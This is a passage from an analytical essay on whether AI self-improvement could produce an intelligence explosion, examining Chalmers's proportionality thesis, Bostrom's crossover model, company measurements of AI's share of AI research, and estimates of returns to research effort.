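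Chalmers states the thesis formally, using G for a system's intelligence and G′ for the intelligence of the best system it could create. The thesis is that whenever one system has a higher G than another, its G′ is higher by at least the same ratio. If one designer is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it could build is at least 10% more intelligent than the other's best. Because the thesis compares two designers, it is a much stronger condition than Good's remark that a machine could design a better machine, which compares a designer with its product.

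### Gains that shrink

Suppose people score 100 on some scale of intelligence, and the best machine they can build scores 110. That machine then builds one that scores 115.5. Each designer has built something more intelligent than itself, as Good expected, but the thesis has already failed, because a designer 10% more intelligent than people has built something only 5% better than the best that people could build. If the gains keep halving, the next machines score 118.4, 119.9 and 120.6, and no machine ever reaches 121.4.

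With a steady gain of 10%, by contrast, the 49th generation is 107 times as intelligent as the people who started the series. Gains can also shrink and still add up without limit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University notes that this happens when the nth step adds 1/n, since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually passes every number. So if the gains are 10%, then half of 10%, then a third of 10%, and so on, there is no ceiling. But the growth is so slow that even at one generation a second, a hundredfold rise would take more than a hundred times the age of the universe.

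| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 generations (start = 1) | Ceiling | Generations to a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 2.59 | None | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … (10% divided by n) | 1.33 | None | About 60 billion billion |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … (halving) | 1.21 | About 1.21 | Never |

Each system builds a better one in every row of the table, but only the first row leads to superintelligence soon enough to matter.

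McDermott raised the problem that each increase could be smaller than the last. Chalmers replied that the definitions exclude such a series, because each system has to surpass its maker by at least the same amount, δ. He is right about the definitions, since δ is 10 points in the example and the machine at 115.5 therefore doesn't qualify as an AI₂. But then the series stops at AI₁, which supports the argument no better than a series that levels off would. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on the thesis, and he suspects that the prospects for a full singularity depend largely on it.

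### How the thesis could fail

According to Chalmers, the thesis could be false if intelligence has an upper limit, if returns diminish, or if intelligence is only weakly linked to skill at design.

An upper limit damages the argument only if it lies below superintelligence. Chalmers takes diminishing returns more seriously, calling them "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle". One of his answers is that designers don't have to improve a system in small steps. They can notice a promising kind of system that is quite different from the current one and build it directly, which he calls "hill-leaping". This does happen in engineering, but that doesn't guarantee that designers will keep finding promising kinds of system. He also argues that a limited rise in intelligence, combined with a large rise in speed, would have some of the effects of an explosion. That may be true, but it is a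 fallback in case the thesis fails.

Teaching is an example of how the link between intelligence and design could be weak. Even if someone did train the "superteacher" of the Berkeley parody, Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10% better would produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. However good the teaching is, the capacity of the pupils' brains may cause diminishing returns. AI design looks most different here, because a designer of AI can enlarge or rebuild the "pupil". That removes one reason to expect diminishing returns, though there may be others.

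Chalmers's weaker version of the thesis covers only one class of systems and a limited number of generations, such as 100. It is much easier to believe, but it still excludes many possibilities. A hundredfold rise over 100 generations requires an average gain of 4.7% per generation, and the gains in the halving series fall below that at the third step.

A critic of the weaker version has to argue that the gains become too small *before* superintelligence, while a defender has to give some reason to think that they stay large enough for dozens of generations of systems, all more advanced than any that exist today.

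### Turing and the average person

Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He expects a 10% rise in abilities related to intelligence to bring many breakthroughs, and so a rise of well over 10% in the next generation. He supports this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed "nothing of importance".

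Thorstad makes two replies. First, the example covers only a single moment. Sceptics can accept that the thesis held at some point in the history of computing and still doubt that it keeps holding through a long process of self-improvement. Second, Turing worked when the field was new and nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, which is when one would least expect diminishing returns.

Thorstad's other reply is that Chalmers's thesis is about what greater *intelligence* does for design, but his example concerns a difference in *design ability*. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer. Thorstad points out that restating the whole example in terms of design ability doesn't work either, because Turing's computers had no obvious ability to design anything, so there is no product to compare. It is also unclear whether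 the gap between Turing and an average person was small, and his achievements are a good reason to think it was enormous.

Both replies succeed. The weaker version of the thesis helps Chalmers a bit against the first reply, since he needs the pattern to last for only a few dozen steps. But Turing's case lies within the human range, and all of those steps lie above it. Thorstad doesn't mention that Turing had years of training in mathematical logic and the average person has none, so some of the difference in what they designed is due to education rather than intelligence.

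Thorstad has shown that Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is very weak, but not that the thesis is false. The most direct response to Thorstad is a 2025 paper by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, announced in a forum post, *rebooting the singularity*. They use two strategies, neither of which relies on Turing. First, they separate a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version is far easier to defend, although it is nearly as worrying for AI safety. For the strong version, they use data on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when fast growth would occur.

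One possibility raised in the discussion under that post is that a company could increase design effort without any increase in intelligence, by running many copies of one AI researcher. A critic objected that doubling the computation doesn't make a chatbot's answers twice as good, and that the copies would all share the same ideas. The reply was that a lab that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates, whereas each copy of an imagined talented researcher, Ava, would be as good as the first and could retrain in something new. The critic accepted this for a couple of copies but thought a company made up only of Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory".

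Both sides have a point, but they disagree about how soon extra copies stop being useful. If copies stay useful for long enough, AI research could speed up a great deal even if the proportionality thesis is false. But each of a million copies of a good researcher is no more intelligent than the original. The copies would still have to discover how to make a more intelligent system, and a later section covers how much research that takes.

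A similar argument took place in the comments on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper. One commenter pointed out that some standard models of economic growth predict accelerating growth even when ideas become much harder to find, provided that AI can do most work and that output can pay for more AI workers. A reply in the paper's defence was that diminishing returns are only one of its five reasons for doubt and could be outweighed by a strong enough argument. Another commenter then asked what evidence would convince Thorstad, short of the explosion itself. This is a fair question, but it is hard to answer without first settling how to measure intelligence.

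### The choice of scale

Suppose that each machine designs one twice as intelligent as itself, so that successive machines score 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Doubling a designer's intelligence then doubles the intelligence of what it can build, so the thesis holds on this scale. Another scale could use the base-2 logarithm of these scores, which counts doublings from 1 and gives the same machines scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The machine at 1 can build a 2, and the machine at 2 can build a 3. A 100% rise in intelligence now brings only a 50% rise in design ability, so the thesis fails even though the machines are the same.

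Chess provides a real example. In a blog series on the singularity, Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, plotted chess programs' Elo ratings from the 1980s onwards. The difference between two players' Elo ratings is used to predict the results of their games. The programs' ratings rose in a remarkably straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing capacity and algorithm performance both grew exponentially. CITP calls Elo the "natural measure" of chess skill and concludes that exponential growth in the inputs produced only linear growth in the output.

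Ord disputes that description. An Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A player 100 points ahead wins about 64% of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a lead of 1,000 points means odds of about 316 to 1. If programs gain a steady number of Elo points each year, their odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Ord thinks it is unclear which description of progress in chess is better.

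Thorstad extends his argument beyond chess by citing a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which also covered Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In every case, exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent over that period, and he asks what notion of intelligence could make sense of that. He invites anyone who rejects his measures to propose others that show consistent exponential growth.

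The odds in chess are such a measure, but they meet the challenge too easily, since anyone can turn a straight line into an exponential curve by raising 10 to the power of the score. There has to be some reason to care about the new scale. Chess offers little reason, because a program that wins 99.9% of its games is hardly worse than one that wins 99.99%. The same difference matters a lot for an agent that must get thousands of steps right in a row, because cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent work about ten times as long before it makes a mistake. The right scale depends on what the ability is for, and the thesis is about designing AI, not about chess or weather.

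There is also a case for the logarithmic scale. A LessWrong post, *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, observes that AI systems' test scores form symmetrical curves with roughly the same slope when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute. On an ordinary scale, the curves are lopsided and vary greatly in width. The logarithmic scale also fits the statistical models that psychologists use for human tests, so it corresponds well to IQ, the measure of intelligence that people have some feeling for. This is a good reason to use it to describe test results. But psychologists set IQ scores by ranking people against one another, so equal gaps in IQ need not be equal gaps in anything else, including the ability to design AI.

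Thorstad's evidence is about how computing power affects performance, so it bears only indirectly on the thesis, which is about how intelligence affects design ability. The evidence is more relevant if AI designers improve their successors mainly by making better use of compute. Suppose that every fixed step in intelligence requires ten times the effective compute. Then each generation of designers has to find another tenfold improvement, and the thesis requires that their extra intelligence be enough to find it. Thorstad's data suggest this would be hard, but they can't show whether more intelligent designers would succeed.

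On some measures, a designer can't even build a machine as intelligent as itself. The mathematician Samuel Alexander's *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) rates an idealised machine by the ordinals it knows, which are numbers that continue counting beyond infinity. If a designer knows its creation's code and knows that the creation believes only mathematical truths, it can work out an ordinal larger than any the creation knows, so the creation must be less intelligent than its designer. This may not hold if two designers each write part of the code and keep that part secret from the other.

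This is no obstacle to real AI research, because developers have their models' code and weights but don't know that everything a model accepts is true. Still, Alexander's result shows that a rigorous definition of intelligence can make the thesis false from the first step.

Ord shows that if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm, and if it levels off, its logarithm does too. The halving series therefore has a ceiling on either scale. But a measure with a maximum can level off while a related measure grows without limit. Ord compares the average time a system works before making a mistake with the percentage of its answers that are right. The time could go to infinity while the percentage rose only to 100.

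### What a test would need

The thesis can be tested only if researchers measure intelligence and design ability separately. Otherwise a system that builds good AI counts as intelligent because it builds good AI, and the thesis becomes true by definition. Researchers also have to choose the scale in advance and justify it, since someone who chooses it after seeing the results can make the thesis appear true or false.

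One possible experiment would score several generations of AI models on tests that involve no AI research. Each model would then get the same chips, data and time, and train the best small model it could without human help. If the thesis holds, the small models should differ by at least the same ratios as their designers. The chips need to be the same because a company's newer models usually come with more hardware. However, a model might be capable of better work than it produced, and skill at training small models may not carry over to large ones.

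*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a statistical test that needs only a record of capability over time. For each period, the test estimates the percentage p by which the rate of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%. It then checks whether p is greater than 1, the condition for singular growth in the simple model described earlier. The prediction that p exceeds 1 is clear and falsifiable, but it is stricter than the proportionality thesis. If every generation took equally long and gained 10%, the series would satisfy the thesis at every step, but p would be exactly 1 and the test would find no singularity. The result also depends on the scale, since the same series has a p of 0 if capability is the logarithm of the original measure. And a historical record mixes the contribution of better AI designers with those of more researchers and more chips, so a high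 p wouldn't show which of them was responsible.

No finite record could establish the unlimited version of the thesis. The halving series and the series that divides 10% by n both begin with gains of 10% and 5%, and first differ in the third generation, at 2.5% and 3.3%. A measure too coarse to detect that difference couldn't distinguish a process with a ceiling from one without. Chalmers's weaker version is easier to test if its defenders specify the class of systems, the scale and the number of generations. They might predict, for example, that the average gain will stay above 4.7% for 100 generations. A few generations of much smaller gains would already be evidence against that prediction.

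## How much of the work of improving AI is done by AI

Making an AI better at designing AI changes little if it does only a small part of the design work. If a model contributes 1% of the effort behind its successor, doubling its contribution raises the total effort by about 1%. An intelligence explosion therefore requires AI systems to do a large share of the work and do it well.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the relation between effort and progress into one equation:

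rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. The equation predicts nothing until someone specifies how these two quantities change, because one can always attribute a slowdown to higher recalcitrance.

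### The crossover

The effort that goes into improving an AI system, which Bostrom calls optimisation power, can come from the system, the project building it or the rest of the world. At the start nearly all of it comes from people, who don't get better at research just because the system does. Bostrom's crossover is the point at which the system contributes more than everyone else combined. After that, most of the effort behind each improvement comes from the system, so that effort grows as the system improves. This feedback strengthens gradually both before and after the crossover, with no sudden change at that point.

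Suppose the system supplies all the optimisation power, in proportion to its intelligence I, and recalcitrance is a constant, k. Then dI/dt = I/k, and intelligence grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time of 0.69k. Even with no people involved, this growth would be too slow to call an explosion if each doubling took 20 years.

Suppose recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, so that a system twice as intelligent needs half as much effort for its next unit of intelligence. Dividing I by 1/I gives dI/dt = I², so intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, dI/dt is constant and growth is linear, even though machines do all the work.

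Bostrom's best-known example begins before the crossover, when people supply a constant effort, c, and the system's intelligence, I, doubles every 18 months. Constant effort produces steady doubling only if recalcitrance falls as the inverse of intelligence, and Bostrom supposes that it continues to fall that way. Once the system contributes too, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. At the crossover, where I equals c, the total effort is twice what people supply. The next three doublings take 7.5, 4.7 and 2.7 months, and in this model intelligence reaches infinity 18 months after the crossover.

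Bostrom offered this as an illustration and expected growth to slow near physical limits, if not sooner. He claimed only that the feedback tends to make the rise faster than it would otherwise be. That claim is modest and hard to dispute, but people tend to remember the 18-month figure instead.

Bostrom described the initial doubling time as roughly in line with past gains in hardware and software. Thorstad objects that those gains required increasing effort, because the chip industry had to employ many more researchers to keep up its pace. Doubling computing capacity is also not the same as doubling intelligence.

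Recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense can fall even while research effort grows, as long as effort grows more slowly than capability. The chip industry's research staff certainly didn't grow 33 million-fold, as the number of transistors on a chip did, so the growth in effort is a less serious problem than the gap between computing capacity and intelligence. If each fixed step in intelligence takes ten times as much computation, the growth in transistors amounts to steady steps in intelligence that required more and more researchers, which means recalcitrance was rising.

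Bostrom also gave reasons to expect recalcitrance to drop around human level. A new human-level system might have plenty of idle computers to run on and a whole internet of text to learn from. But developers have already used most of this advantage to train much weaker models, on a large part of the internet and with as many chips as they could afford.

### Loops that have not exploded

Products have long helped make their own successors. The writer Ramez Naam gave the example of Intel, whose collective intelligence far exceeds any one person's and which designs its new chips on computers that run on its old ones. Chips improved exponentially for decades, but this feedback loop never led to runaway improvement. The AI researcher François Chollet made a similar argument about science in 2017. Science produces instruments, mathematics and computers that make scientists more capable, yet by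 his account progress has been roughly linear while the resources devoted to science have grown exponentially.

These examples refute the idea that any self-improving loop must explode. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) accept that earlier technologies had feedback loops too, but argue that AI may contribute more to its own next generation. A faster chip speeds up the simulations that engineers run, but the engineers still have to decide what to build. An AI system could take over the engineers' part too, and as it does, each advance in software speeds up more of the research.

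To see how much AI's share of the work matters, suppose AI does its part instantly, while the rest has to happen in sequence and takes people as long as before.

| Share of the work AI does instantly | Speed of research, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Intel's chips could become enormously faster and still leave the company near the top of the table. This answers Naam well, because his loop was always well short of the crossover. It only partly answers Chollet, because science also slowed as discoveries became harder to make. An automated workforce would face that problem too, and would have to grow fast enough to make up for the added difficulty.

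Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI did all the work of improving AI, and efficiency kept improving at today's pace, the AI workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

### What the companies have measured

AI companies report very different figures for how much of the work of improving AI is done by AI, depending on what they count. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. But writing code is only part of research, which also includes deciding what the code is for.

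Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works with no human involvement. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and a person only supervises. Anthropic describes work at this level as led by Claude.

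*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's share of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the level of AI involvement. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work and was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

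Reports differ slightly on the starting point. IT之家 puts the share that Claude led at under 1% in February, while Chan and colleagues, citing the same Anthropic post, say it rose from 1% in March. Both could be right, and either way almost all of the rise took place within about half a year.

Part of this large increase may come from the way the index works. A task counts as led by AI once it reaches level 4, so if many tasks were just below that level in the spring, a moderate improvement in Claude could have raised them all to it at about the same time. Using Claude to rate the tasks is also a weakness, though a company can hardly pay people to study 15,000 of them. A model that overlooks a certain kind of mistake when it does research may overlook it again when it rates research. Comparing Claude's ratings with those of outside experts on a random sample of tasks would show how much this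 affects the results.

AI's measured share of the work also depends on how the work is divided into categories. Epoch AI compiled its own list of just over sixty AI research tasks from the literature and brainstorming, and calls it a first attempt. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes the more basic objection that AI changes *what* work a company does. If agents make small experiments easy to run, researchers will order thousands that nobody would have run before. AI's share of the work then rises even though people do as much as before, and the extra experiments may be the least valuable ones.

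OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at the research tasks that staff give them. The November instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates vary widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed 75% of those that involved writing complex code for inference.

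This doesn't mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and presumably avoid those they expect an agent to get wrong. Choosing the tasks is also part of the work, and often the most important part. In the September instalment, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up.

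OpenAI also reports that its research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day a human researcher works. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) notes that this figure measures running time, not discoveries. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full day to the total.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The companies also choose the measures. These releases are still good evidence that AI's share of the work is rising fast, since measures as different as code, task ratings and success rates all indicate a rise. They are much weaker evidence of how large that share is.

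### The length of tasks that AI can complete

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure from outside the companies called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% probability, where length means the time a skilled person would need. METR measures how long people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to the model. It fits a curve to the model's chance of success against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The model may take far less time than a person to do the same task.

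According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 could complete tasks that take programmers about two seconds, and GPT-5 could complete tasks that take them about three hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. Chan and colleagues report that the length of task AI can complete at first doubled about every seven months, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. They calculate that if this continues, AI will be able to complete research tasks by mid-2028 that take an expert several months. That date allows for some slowing, since doubling every three months from 12 hours would reach three working months by the summer of 2027.

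Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are getting harder to measure, which is one reason extrapolating this far is risky. Measuring a one-month horizon directly requires paying skilled people to work for a month on each test task, and hiring enough of them to get a reliable average.

Test tasks may also be easier than real ones of the same length. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on two-to-four-hour tasks, which would put their horizon on the company's own research at a few hours at most. A rival's model had reached 12 hours on METR's tests eight months earlier. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a likely reason for the gap is that a test comes with clear instructions and a way of scoring the result, while a task in a working laboratory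 often depends on things like a recent conversation with a colleague.

### More work is not the same as faster progress

AI can do a great deal of work without speeding up progress proportionally. If a firm's developers use AI to write twice as much code, the firm may not release twice as many products, even if the extra code is as good as the rest. A product needs more than code, and a firm has only so many products worth releasing.

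In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), respondents typically thought AI tools had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for jobs they would not otherwise have bothered to do.

Two months later, METR (2026) estimated what a rise in code output implies about researchers' productivity. Contributors at Anthropic were producing eight times as much code as before. The simplest version of METR's model multiplies productivity by eight raised to the power of the share of time that coding used to take. If that share was a third, researchers would be about twice as productive, since the cube root of eight is two. The result hardly changes if coding is a better or worse substitute for the rest of the job, because researchers shift their time accordingly.

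Doubling researchers' productivity does not double the pace of AI progress, because progress also depends on compute. Anthropic once reported that its staff were about four times as productive with its Mythos model, and estimated that doubling overall progress would require roughly ten times that gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this reasoning and guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast.

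The best evidence about the speed of AI improvement comes from a study in which METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. They examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

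These figures allow a rough estimate of how close Anthropic is to Bostrom's crossover. The estimate sets the earlier pace at 1 and attributes all of it to people. The pace is now 2, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, so AI contributes 0.8 out of 2, or 40%. If the pace has risen only to 1.3, AI contributes 18%. If it has risen to 3, AI contributes 53%, and Anthropic has already passed the crossover. The estimate assumes that recalcitrance has stayed the same and that the contributions of people and AI simply add up. It also credits people with progress that came from larger training runs, and correcting for that would make AI's share of the design effort larger. Bostrom's condition, which was hypothetical in 2014, may therefore be close to being met at Anthropic.

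METR's numbers warrant caution. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's progress since October 2025 is 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which AI learns most easily. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion.

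However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was less surprised and thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. METR's findings give that forecast only limited support, because METR observed that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described early signs that it soon might.

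### A workforce of millions

If AI does become as good as expert researchers, a company could have a very large number of AI systems doing this work at once. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this workforce from the compute that OpenAI already uses to run its models, which can produce about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues take as one researcher's day of work. The compute would therefore supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ.

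The calculation assumes that an expert-level system would need no more compute to run than today's models. Recent gains in ability have come partly from letting models write much more before they answer, so a day of a researcher's work could well take more tokens than it did in the test runs. The estimate also uses all of OpenAI's inference compute, which would leave none for its customers. But even if the company kept 99% of that compute for other purposes, the central estimate would be 200,000 researchers.

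OpenAI's current ratio of about three agent workdays to one human workday is far below this. Compute on that scale already exists, so the main limits today are probably how much useful work the agents can do and how much of it people can direct. Better agents would raise both limits. A company could then increase its research workforce a thousandfold without hiring anyone, but it would not make a thousand times the progress if each advance took more research than the last.

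## How much progress each increase in research effort buys

Research usually gets harder as a field matures, because people make the easy discoveries first. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish caught are near the surface and bite readily. The remaining fish are deeper and warier, so the wait between catches grows from minutes to days or weeks.

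The best-known evidence for this comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Bloom's team found that keeping up this pace took roughly eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad adds that a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

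Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would still face this problem, because fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents". Once the easy discoveries have been made, even a more skilled researcher is left with the hard ones. He grants that AI systems would have a small advantage, since research slows down partly because each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can contribute, and machines are good at absorbing large amounts of knowledge. But AI systems that take over AI research will inherit a field in which people have already removed duplicated text from the training data and worked out how large a model should be for a given amount of compute.

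Thorstad is right that changing who does the research doesn't replenish the supply of easy discoveries. But in an intelligence explosion, each discovery would also increase the number of researchers. Whether research speeds up or slows down depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the problem gets harder.

### The growth model

Most attempts to compare the two start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy:

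Ȧ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Applied to AI, the symbols have these meanings:

- A is software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI software gets out of a given amount of computation.
- Ȧ is the rate at which A is rising.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) expresses how well research can be shared out. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work.
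- β (beta) expresses how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

Ȧ/A = δL^λ A^(−β)

If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls as software improves, which is the effect Thorstad describes with his pond analogy.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so L = CA. Substituting CA for L gives:

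Ȧ/A = δC^λ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Growth accelerates only if r exceeds 1. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, software efficiency doubles r times.

The case where λ is 1 shows most simply why the threshold for r is 1. If r is 0.5, cumulative research has to quadruple for efficiency to double, so each doubling takes four times as much work as the one before. The AI workforce has only doubled, so the work takes twice as long. If r is 2, each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much work as the last, and a workforce twice the size finishes it in 71% of the time.

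In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β rather than the ratio λ/β. This exponent is the p in the simple model dA/dt = kAᵖ. Both quantities exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but they usually differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1.

As an example, suppose that β is 0.5 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

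| r | λ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 11.2 months | 6.4 months | About 90 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 12.9 months | 22.4 months | About 167 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. With an r of 1.2, they take seven and a half years. Progress accelerates throughout, but few people would call this an explosion. The next ten doublings would take 45 months at an r of 1.2, 120 months at 1 and 334 months at 0.8. The differences are tiny at the start, and nobody could distinguish a doubling time of 11.2 months from one of 12.9 with today's measurements of software progress, so a company might not know for years whether its progress was speeding up or slowing down.

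### How researchers estimate r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if both have been growing at steady exponential rates for a long time. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the naive method and shows that its estimates can be badly wrong.

Erdil and colleagues get their best data from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared platform. They measure research effort by the number of tests per day and efficiency by how much less computation the program needs to play equally well. Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the naive method gives an r of 2.4. A fuller statistical model fitted to the same records gives 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15.

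The two methods therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether progress would speed up or slow down if a chess program did its own research. The naive method attributes all progress to growth in research effort. But if the developers had run the same number of tests every day, Stockfish would still have improved, and the naive method would have given an infinite r. Even the better estimate has a weakness, because developers may run more tests when a line of work looks promising, in which case progress is partly causing the effort.

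Few other fields have records this good. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two older kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of efficiency gain and a count of the people publishing on the subject. With so little data, their estimates of r depend partly on their starting assumption, a very wide spread of possible values centred on 1. For SAT solvers (older programs that solve logic problems such as 3-SAT), they had to infer even the average rate. They combined another paper's remark that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

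Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the same approach to language models and got 1.89, measuring research effort by the number of papers on language processing. They acknowledge problems with this measure. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", an idea that came largely from computer vision research. Counting only language papers leaves that research out, but adding all vision papers would include a lot of work that has nothing to do with language models.

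They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's own resources. Each year from 2022 to 2025, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models rose about threefold. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, roughly their shares of research spending, r is about 0.96. That is half the estimate for the same field from counting papers. This measure is also flawed, because OpenAI uses ideas from universities and other companies. If research elsewhere grew more slowly, the true r would be higher.

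The most recent estimate is by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Earlier studies of AI mostly measured how efficiently developers *train* models, but the number of AI researchers that fit on a fixed stock of chips depends on how efficiently the models *run*. Tadepalli pools one estimate of running efficiency with three estimates based on training, and concludes that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. The resulting r is 1.07, so doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, when 2 is the minimum for keeping up the pace. (This is one of two conditions for an explosion in Tadepalli's model. The other concerns the tasks that only people can do.)

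The four estimates that went into this figure differ more than tenfold. The highest comes from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The lowest comes from an experiment that retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. Nearly all the gains between 2012 and 2023 that the experimenters could account for depended on the scale of training, and those that didn't came to only about 2.6-fold over the whole period. Used alone, the highest estimate would give an r of about 1.4 and the lowest about 0.1.

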